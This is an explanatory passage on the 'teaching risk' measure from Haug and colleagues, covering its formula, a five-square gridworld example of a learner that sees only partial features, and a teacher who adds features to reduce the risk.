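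The worst case depends on how much of the true reward lies in those invisible directions. Haug and colleagues call this the teaching risk:

ρ = max θ*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

ρ ranges from 0 to 1 when θ* is scaled to length 1, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. If the learner exactly matches the teacher's visible feature counts, their true rewards differ by at most ρ times the distance between their full feature counts.

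Haug and colleagues give the example of a row of five squares with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, before scaling. The learner can see only whether it is on the middle square. The optimal policy is to go right and then alternate between the last two squares, which earns an average of 0.75 per step in the long run. Going left and alternating between the first two squares looks the same to this learner but earns −0.75. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle square and the one to its right, the learner may copy the mirror image of that, which earns −0.25. Haug and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, the learner does better after watching a teacher who isn't optimal. The teacher gives up performance, as it might to inform a learner, but here the demonstration only limits the learner's possible loss and doesn't show which side is better.

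The teaching risk in this example is 1, the highest possible, because the one feature the learner can see has no effect on the reward. Haug and colleagues let the teacher add features to what the learner sees, for example by fitting a new sensor, and the teacher chooses whichever feature lowers the risk most. In this example, adding either end square first lowers the risk to 0.77, and adding the other lowers it to 0.45. The teacher can then go back to demonstrating, because the learner can now see most of what affects the reward.
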